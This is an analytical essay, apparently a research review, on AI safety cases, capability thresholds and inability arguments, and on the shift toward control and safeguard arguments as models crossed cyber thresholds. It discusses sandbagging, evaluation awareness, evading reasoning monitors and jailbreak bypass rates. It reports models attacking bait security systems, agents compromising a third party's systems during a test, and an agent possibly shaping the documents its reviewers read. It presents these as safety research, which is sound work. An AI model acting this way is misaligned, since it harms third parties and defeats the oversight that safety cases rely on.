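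*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that ability thresholds often neglect the world outside the model. If attackers become better organized, a model can become more dangerous even though its test scores stay the same. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies they assessed did little or nothing to track such changes, scoring 10% or less on that criterion.

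The wording of the thresholds leaves a lot to judgment. As of January 2026, Amazon's cyber threshold was "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker. Microsoft's "High" level was "meaningful uplift" for an attacker of low to medium skill, and OpenAI's included automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" uplift have no agreed definition, and that it is unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

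Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. A company that copied the best practice of every other company would score 39% in this area.

None of the 12 stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, or documented how it had decided. DeepMind's framework explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, so the reviewers of the scheming case couldn't have taken a harm threshold from it either.

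A few thresholds are more precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes a gain as large as that from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. People could check whether this had happened, but precision alone doesn't explain why the figure should be a fifth rather than a third or a tenth.

Thresholds can also change after test results are known. xAI published a draft framework with specific ability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because of the results. A developer can avoid suspicion by publishing its thresholds before testing and explaining any later change.

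These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well with thresholds that are far too high, and that another could have better internal practices than it describes publicly. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Their study also isn't fully independent of the DeepMind review, because Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI worked on both.

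### What the European code adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for more of the reasoning behind a threshold. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes its safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Developers that sign the code commit to specifying criteria for when a risk is acceptable and using them to decide whether to release a model.

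According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer must compare each risk with tiers it set in advance. It must also quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in its tests and the chance that people will get around its safeguards. The developer in the invented example would therefore have to state and defend a margin, not just report that 30% is less than 50%.

The developer still specifies the criteria, so it can follow the procedure and yet choose a poor threshold. A vague threshold is also hard to enforce. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised to act when its model gives "meaningful uplift", a regulator would first have to establish how much uplift that is.

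## How much confidence is left when the doubts are combined?

An inability argument can deserve little confidence even when no step is obviously weak, because its conclusion depends on every step. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of five things: that the harm requires the ability it tested, that the proxy tasks are fair, that the testers brought out everything the model could do, that later changes won't matter, and that the threshold is right. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five steps hold is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%.

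### Seven links in a chain

Barrett and colleagues (2025) worked through this arithmetic on a small piece of the cyber template, the branch on novel attacks, after filling in details that Goemans and colleagues had left open. Their claim is that people would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

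Each of these three steps has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A final side-claim, that the steps follow one another without delay, brings the total to seven components. Barrett and colleagues asked how sure someone must be of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. Two methods give the answer of about 99.3%.

If the components are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.993 to the power of 7, or about 95.2%. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% instead gives a total doubt of 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%. The two methods give similar results when the doubts are small, but the results differ more as the doubts or the number of components grow.

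| Confidence in each component | 7 components: multiplied | 7 components: doubts added | 30 components: multiplied | 30 components: doubts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 21% | 0% |

Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, between 60% and 90% for each component. Multiplying them gave about 17%. The other method gave zero, because the doubts added up to 150%.

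It is hard to be 99.3% sure of anything in this fragment, since that means being wrong only about once in 143 such judgments. One component, for example, is that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

### When does the arithmetic apply?

Multiplying assumes that the components are independent. Adding the doubts does not, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related, so adding gives a minimum confidence in the whole. With thirty components at 99.3% each, that minimum is 79%. Confidence could be as high as 99.3% if a single cause, such as an underfunded safety team, would make all thirty fail together.

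Both methods also assume that a claim holds only if every step supporting it holds. Even the seven-day claim doesn't quite fit this assumption, because if detection took only half a day, the revision could take five and a half days.

A second line of evidence can raise confidence when either line would be enough to support the claim. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so confidence rises to 99%. Here, dependence lowers confidence. If the same flaw would spoil both lines, the second adds nothing and confidence stays at 90%.

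Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the two methods, no longer recommend either for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they object that the results are always very low at the top of the tree and hardly reflect the shape of the argument. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several subclaims. The subclaims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same worry in different ways, as when engineers both run a program and analyze its code. In the second case, confidence can rise on the way up the tree.

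They still consider the old calculation right for some steps, and the main steps of an inability argument seem to be among them. Better elicitation can't make up for testing an ability the harm doesn't require, nor can fair proxy tasks make up for a threshold that is too high. Diverse evidence can strengthen each step, but the argument still needs all of them.

### How much does a piece of evidence add?

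Barrett and colleagues judge whether a test has strengthened a claim by comparing the claim's probability before and after the result. One measure, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the later probability minus the earlier one. Another, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one.

In the invented example from the start, 70% of all models lacked the dangerous ability. Among models that failed the good test, 96% lacked it, a gain of 26 points, compared with 79% among those that failed the poor test, a gain of nine.

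A further measure covers a second piece of evidence. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two results, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises confidence. It is large when, given the first result, the second is likely if the claim is true but unlikely otherwise. If the model fails another poor test that is independent of the first, the right side is 0.95 divided by about 0.875, or 1.09, so confidence rises from 79% to 85%. If the second test is a near copy that always gives the same result, both numbers on the right are 1 and confidence stays at 79%.

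Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not specify how experts should arrive at these probabilities or how much weight is enough. The measures are still useful for comparing two tests a developer might run next.

### Two conclusions from one method

DeepMind's scheming case seems to have a backup that reduces the overall doubt, because DeepMind counts a model as safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose the conclusion that the model lacks stealth and the conclusion that it lacks situational awareness each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both conclusions are wrong.

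But both conclusions rest on the same kind of test. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a shared fault, such as poor elicitation or sandbagging, spoils both sets of tests. Suppose also that the remaining doubts are independent and just large enough to give each conclusion a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then slightly over 8%, so the backup reduces the doubt from 10% to about 8%, instead of to 1%.

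Adding more tests of the same type would not change that 8%. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, engineers in other industries would combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design, checks on the development process and independent assessment. The reviewers found that DeepMind relied almost exclusively on tests of behavior and gave no argument that these were enough.

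### Fifty experts who are one model

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the previous round before each new one. The rounds ended when the estimates were close together, or after five rounds.

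They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the Metaculus forecasts did. They then asked the panel how likely investigation was to confirm each of the cyber template's eight defeaters. It gave 19% for a scheming model defeating fine-tuning (D8.3) and between 62% and 73% for the other seven.

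Taken at face value, these figures leave little confidence in the inability argument. The most likely defeater, that attackers have better training data than the testers (D8.2), has a 73% chance of being confirmed, so the chance that none of the eight is confirmed is at most 27%. If the eight are independent, it is about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues caution that the template is unfinished and that they expect further work to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

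We also have little reason to trust the exact figures. Ten repeat runs varied by only a few points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favor because outsiders can reproduce the result. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but nobody has yet established whether most of these defeaters are true. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human experts with models, which would at least make the panel more diverse.

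### Why many practitioners distrust the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. Barrett and colleagues counted 13 who had a negative view of numerical methods, one who had a positive view, and five who had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn the qualitative information behind a claim into a single number. Others didn't trust the methods' results. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

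Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so the 13 out of 19 may not represent the profession. But some research supports the practitioners' distrust. According to *Assurance 2.0*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for putting numbers on confidence. Diemert and colleagues report that the pair mostly failed or got implausible results when they tried to reproduce the published examples.

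The simple methods can also penalize good work. If a developer notices a hidden assumption and adds it to the argument as a new claim, the calculated confidence falls because there is one more thing to doubt. The argument then scores lower than a rival that leaves the assumption out, even though the developer has been more honest.

Both verbal and numerical statements of confidence can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also note that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers were worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

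Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues agree with their earlier advice to use the results for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument, rather than as a trusted figure for the whole argument. By that standard, the 99.3% figure is a useful warning about long chains, but a developer shouldn't use it as a pass mark.

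### Which doubts to tackle first

The same study offers two tools that depend less on exact probabilities. One is a checklist of 19 questions about faulty reasoning, future uncertainty, gaps in the argument and the biases of the people writing it. Some questions cover specific flaws, such as designing a test on the assumption that the model lacks the ability in question, using "uplift" inconsistently in the argument, or choosing an unusually hard proxy task. A developer can easily tick others, such as whether it has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, without reducing any doubt.

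The other tool is a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Developers start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that investigation will confirm the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if investigation refuted the defeater. Each term can also have a weight. In the worked example, the doubt that attacks might go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the developer should investigate the doubt about detection first.

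With equal weights, impact hardly affects the ranking. If two defeaters take the same effort, a trivial one with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.01 would outrank a serious one with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.5. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the impact figures were about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise teams to check how the weights change the ranking. The method also treats defeaters as independent, although investigating one will often settle part of another.

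### Three billion failures in a row

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case raise a more basic objection, that black-box testing (observing what a system does without examining how it works) can't provide enough assurance on its own for a system that could cause severe harm. They argue that such systems typically have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion, which is too low for this kind of testing to establish.

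The difficulty follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the earlier figure of 300 failures to rule out a success rate above 1%, and 3,000 failures would rule out a rate above 0.1%. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, testers would need about three billion failures and no successes. At one minute per trial, that would take a single copy of the model about 5,700 years.

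The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the working life of all airplanes of one type. Those airplanes can make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no more than about one in a billion per hour. Testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to give a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure.

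Aircraft makers manage with far less testing because they start with good reasons to believe that the system has few or no critical faults. If engineers are already 95% confident that it has no such faults, then after a given number of hours without failure they can expect about ten times as many more. They also need assurance at first only for a few planes over a few months, rather than for the whole fleet's lifetime. For that, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough, and they can then build on the experience.

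### Does aviation's standard fit a claim about ability?

Aviation's figure is a rate of failure per hour of use, whereas an inability claim is about whether a model can do something. A model that can't do it will fail every trial, and the main doubt is whether the trials would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Three billion runs of a bad proxy task wouldn't settle that. Being 95% confident in an inability claim also doesn't imply a 5% chance of disaster, because a model that has the ability may never cause the harm.

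The success rate matters when a model succeeds occasionally and attackers can keep trying. Suppose attackers make ten million attempts a year and society would accept one success in a century. The success rate then has to be below one in a billion, the same number as in aviation. With only 1,000 attempts a year, a rate below one in 100,000 would be enough, and testers would need about 300,000 failures to show it. The right standard therefore depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success, so a developer has to work it out instead of borrowing one from aviation.

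Other safeguards also lower the standard that the tests have to meet. If monitoring independently stopped 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks, a success rate of one in a million would be low enough in the first example, and three million trials could establish it. Barrett and colleagues, in their robotics study, similarly attribute aviation's very high reliability partly to layers of defense. An inability argument cannot count on other safeguards, because it claims that the model is safe without them.

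Developers of frontier models also can't easily copy aviation's shortcut. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody has that for a large language model. Feakins and colleagues stress that planes are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one step. The reviewers are therefore right that tests alone can't support an inability claim at aviation's level. Tests can support a more modest claim, such as a success rate below one in 1,000 on a realistic task.

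### How much certainty should a safety case need?

Bloomfield and Rushby demand that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision, arguing that any weaker standard leaves gaps that could hide a safety flaw. The DeepMind reviewers started from the same standard.

The standard may be impossible to meet for novel attacks, because nobody can properly assess how much risk the remaining doubts carry. Barrett and colleagues point out that if the doubt is whether monitoring would catch an attack nobody has thought of, nobody can say how likely that attack is or how much damage it would do. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that people can recover from attacks they failed to foresee.

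British safety regulation uses a less strict test, which Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI. A risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may go ahead when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators license nuclear plants, for example, even though every plant has some risk of a radioactive leak.

Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues report an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to cases written afterwards to confirm a decision. This reply defends the method well, but it is a weaker defense of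 the two published inability arguments, which mostly concern tests on a finished model.

Even an unfinished safety case can be useful if somebody challenges it. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found the system might launch by accident. They think the most realistic goal for AI is for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks. In the robotics study, they also warn that a safety case may no longer be evidence of such understanding, since people can now have AI write one.

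The two views are closer than they look, because how much doubt matters depends on the decision. As an invented example, suppose that if an inability claim is wrong, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. If the developer is 95% confident in the claim, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. At 80% confidence, it is $2 million. A monitoring system that removes the risk and costs $1 million a year is worth buying if confidence is below 90%.

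A developer that is between 60% and 80% confident can therefore decide to buy the monitoring without settling on an exact figure, because every figure in that range leads to the same decision. If it wants to release the model without monitoring, it has to show that its confidence is above 90%, and then a few percentage points of doubt about elicitation or the threshold could change the decision.

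## What replaced inability claims as models grew more capable?

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues predicted that the first safety cases for frontier AI would rely on inability arguments, but later ones mostly would not. Developers were already testing for dangerous abilities, so they could make reasonable inability arguments with existing methods. But if models kept improving, they would eventually cross the thresholds, and developers would have to argue that a capable model would still not cause unacceptable harm.

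Once developers could no longer claim that a model was unable to cause harm, they could use a control argument, a trustworthiness argument, or an argument from deference, which relies on other AI systems' assessment that the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues warned that no well-established methods existed for supporting any of these arguments, and that nobody had tried them under real conditions. Developers would come to depend on them as their models became more dangerous.

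For the most capable closed models, this change took less than two years.

| Date | Model | Risk | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Weapons, mainly biological | Could not rule out that it had reached the threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Biology | Treated it as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | An OpenAI model | Cyberattacks | Treated a model as High for the first time |
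| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, in development | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out Critical, the level above High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Cyberattacks | Judged it Critical |

### Giving up the claim in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help someone make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do so. Similarly, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as able to help a beginner cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence of this.

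The tests had not settled whether the models could cause the harm, as in the earlier example of a model that scored 30% against a threshold of 50%. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, it should treat such a model as able to cause the harm, as both companies did.

The companies in effect conceded two of the doubts about inability arguments. Written tests might not show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory, and nobody could say with confidence which score marked the dangerous level. The companies no longer had to answer these doubts, because a developer that already assumes its model has the ability is unaffected if its tests understated it.

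That protection extends only up to the level the developer assumes. A company that treats its model as High is still claiming that the model has not reached the next level, and every doubt about inability arguments applies to that claim.

Some of the safeguards adopted out of this caution may have been unnecessary, because the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. But the trial's results appeared in February 2026, and neither company could have waited for them.

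### From High to Critical in seven months

Under OpenAI's framework, a model qualifies for a Critical rating in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

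On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

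Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

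These results are evidence that Astra can do such things. If OpenAI had claimed that it could not, the results would have been a rebutting defeater, whatever the model had scored on other tests.

The dates are also some evidence of how long an inability claim lasts. OpenAI judged a model Critical about seven months after it first treated another as High. DeepMind had expected its scheming case to hold for about four months, which looks reasonable by comparison, but a developer that planned on a year would have been badly wrong.

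### The UK's hardest simulated network

Independent evidence came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built.

AISI built a weak path into its earlier networks for the model to find. It built none into Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not put there. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

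| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Even at that rate, an attacker would rarely need a third attempt. The non-expert in the cyber template has $1,000, enough for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost.

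That attacker would need a version of the model without safeguards, though, because AISI had switched them off for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test was also limited because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Turning the safeguards off is the right way to test an inability claim, but the result then doesn't show what the public can do with the released version. The lack of a security team and the head start made the task easier, so a real company might have stopped the same attack. Still, the network can't have been very easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it.

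Some evidence suggests that defenders would have made a difference. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded every time on its short exercises in attacking networks and exploiting flaws. On exercises in evading detection, the model succeeded 52% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. That rate does not show an inability to evade detection, but evasion was the only one of the three skills that had barely improved.

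AISI believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's own evidence mostly concerned finding and exploiting unknown flaws in particular pieces of software. AISI's results add to that evidence because Zero Energy tested whether a model could complete a whole attack.

These results also make inability arguments about cyberattacks harder to sustain. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A developer would now need a harder test, and if that takes another five months to build, the next models may also pass it the day it is ready.

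### What OpenAI argued instead

OpenAI argued that it could release Astra because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It says the safeguards have to cover both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes without authorization. OpenAI addressed misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding automated filters, and limiting who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. To prevent unauthorized actions, it trained the model to respect restrictions and used monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

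In the terms used by Clymer and colleagues, the safety argument now rests partly on control and partly on trustworthiness, and no longer on inability. Capability thresholds are also used differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member companies judge whether a model has reached a cyber threshold and then decide which safeguards are sufficient. Developers can no longer make an inability argument for a model that crosses the threshold, but they may still be able to release it.

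Safeguards raise their own doubts, several of which resemble the doubts about inability tests. For example, a refusal rate alone isn't enough to show that a safeguard prevents harm, because people can try repeatedly. When OpenAI tested tricks people use to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. The real chance of doing harm should be lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

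Evaluation awareness is probably a worse problem for tests of conduct than it was for tests of inability. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and, as bait, security systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but a model that recognized the bait would also leave it alone.

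An inability argument has an advantage over safeguards because a model that can't do something can't do it anywhere, whether inside the company, during a test, or on a thief's computer. Safeguards work only where someone has switched them on. For example, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incident in which agents taking a cyber test compromised a third party's systems, but those safeguards couldn't have helped if they weren't running during the test.

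After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes universal monitoring and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. These measures apply to use inside the company, which an argument about public safeguards wouldn't cover.

OpenAI is fairly open about the remaining weaknesses. It writes that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and it expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. Its September announcement doesn't estimate the remaining risk, so readers can't check the word "sufficiently" against a number, the same difficulty they had with inability arguments.

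### The robotics company adds its own safeguards

Barrett and colleagues described a similar change in more detail, on a smaller scale. After their imaginary robotics company found that it couldn't rely on DeepMind's scheming case, they designed protections around the coding agent. The company would monitor the agent's code, design its robots to cope if harmful code reached them, watch for attacks on its other systems, and be able to take affected systems out of service.

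This made many of the existing doubts less important without answering them. The team writes that these doubts "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but are less serious when other safeguards support the conclusion.

| Doubt | For the inability argument | Once safeguards support the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes a test and changes its behavior | High severity | Does not apply |
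| The model uses strategies that no human would use | Structural, with no better threshold available | Reduced |
| The model gets past oversight without human-level stealth | Moderate severity | Less important |

The team kept DeepMind's argument in the draft as additional support, but saw "a strong case for removing" it. That case seems right, because an argument with eleven open defeaters adds little confidence and readers may give it more credit than it deserves.

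The doubt still applies to some extent, however, because the company has to test its monitors, and a model that recognizes such a test could behave well during it and badly afterwards. The company can avoid part of this problem by planting harmful code itself and checking whether the monitors catch it, because the result then doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the code that people plant may be easier to catch than what a capable model would write.

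The safeguards also had open defeaters. The agent might act faster than anyone could respond, a doubt the team rated high in severity and did not resolve. The case also relied on four properties being sufficient together, which holds only if no single fault can defeat them all. For one of the controls, the team knew of no established practice in any industry, so it had no record to use in judging how well the control should work.

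Other problems came from the people and products around the agent. Even if the company banned its security staff from using the agent, someone might do so unnoticed. Shutting the agent down would not affect code already in robots sold to customers. An agent working inside a company could also interfere with the safety case itself, for instance by shaping the documents that reviewers read.

The study is therefore good evidence that safeguards can reduce reliance on an inability argument, but not that these safeguards would have been enough. The team had little evidence about the new controls and did not estimate the remaining risk.

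The team dealt with the doubt about successor models better than DeepMind did, because the robotics company would have to validate any new version of Gemini before the agent could add code to the company's products again.

Barrett and colleagues still regret the loss of inability arguments, because a sound one would also apply to customers, whatever oversight they had. They expect that such arguments will probably no longer be possible for the most capable systems. An argument that a model is aligned in every setting would work equally well for customers, but Barrett and colleagues know of none.

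Until one exists, each customer has to design its own controls. The team recommends that AI developers at least state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer has to do to meet them, as makers of car and railway components already do.

### Where inability claims remain

Inability claims persist, but many now concern a higher level of ability. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, it conceded that the model had reached one dangerous level and claimed that it had not reached the next. Sol's failures on Zero Energy support that claim. They are better evidence than most failed tests because the network had no active defenders and the safeguards were off.

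Outside testers make narrower claims. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that "the capabilities we observed" did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This conclusion covers only one company's tests and leaves open what the model might do with more attempts, better tools or different targets. A developer that restated it as "the model cannot attack hardened targets" would be making a claim that Irregular did not make and that OpenAI's own findings contradict for at least some software.

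Inability matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that AISI had found the safety measures of open models largely ineffective. One such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but asking again was enough to get it to comply.

Open models had also matched the cyber performance the best closed models had reached four months earlier, and they were much cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With the template's budget of $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with the Claude models or about 840 with DeepSeek's. The cheaper model may succeed less often, but a developer claiming inability now has to allow for hundreds of long attempts.

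If a developer can't make that claim, it can instead compare its model with those already available, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But if open models are about four months behind, some could reach GPT-6 Astra's level early in 2027, and the developer would then be comparing one dangerous model with another. That forecast is weakly supported because it relies on a single measurement of the gap.

OpenAI relied on an inability claim for automated AI research as recently as August 2025, when it trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but left this area out because the model was so far below the High level. Inability claims are easiest to defend when the gap is this wide, since even a large error in the tests wouldn't close it.

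Inability claims are also still part of the arguments meant to replace them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning protects people only if the model can't do serious harm without revealing it in that reasoning. This is an inability claim about stealth, much like DeepMind's. To support it, the developer has to show that the model fails to evade the monitor even when it tries.
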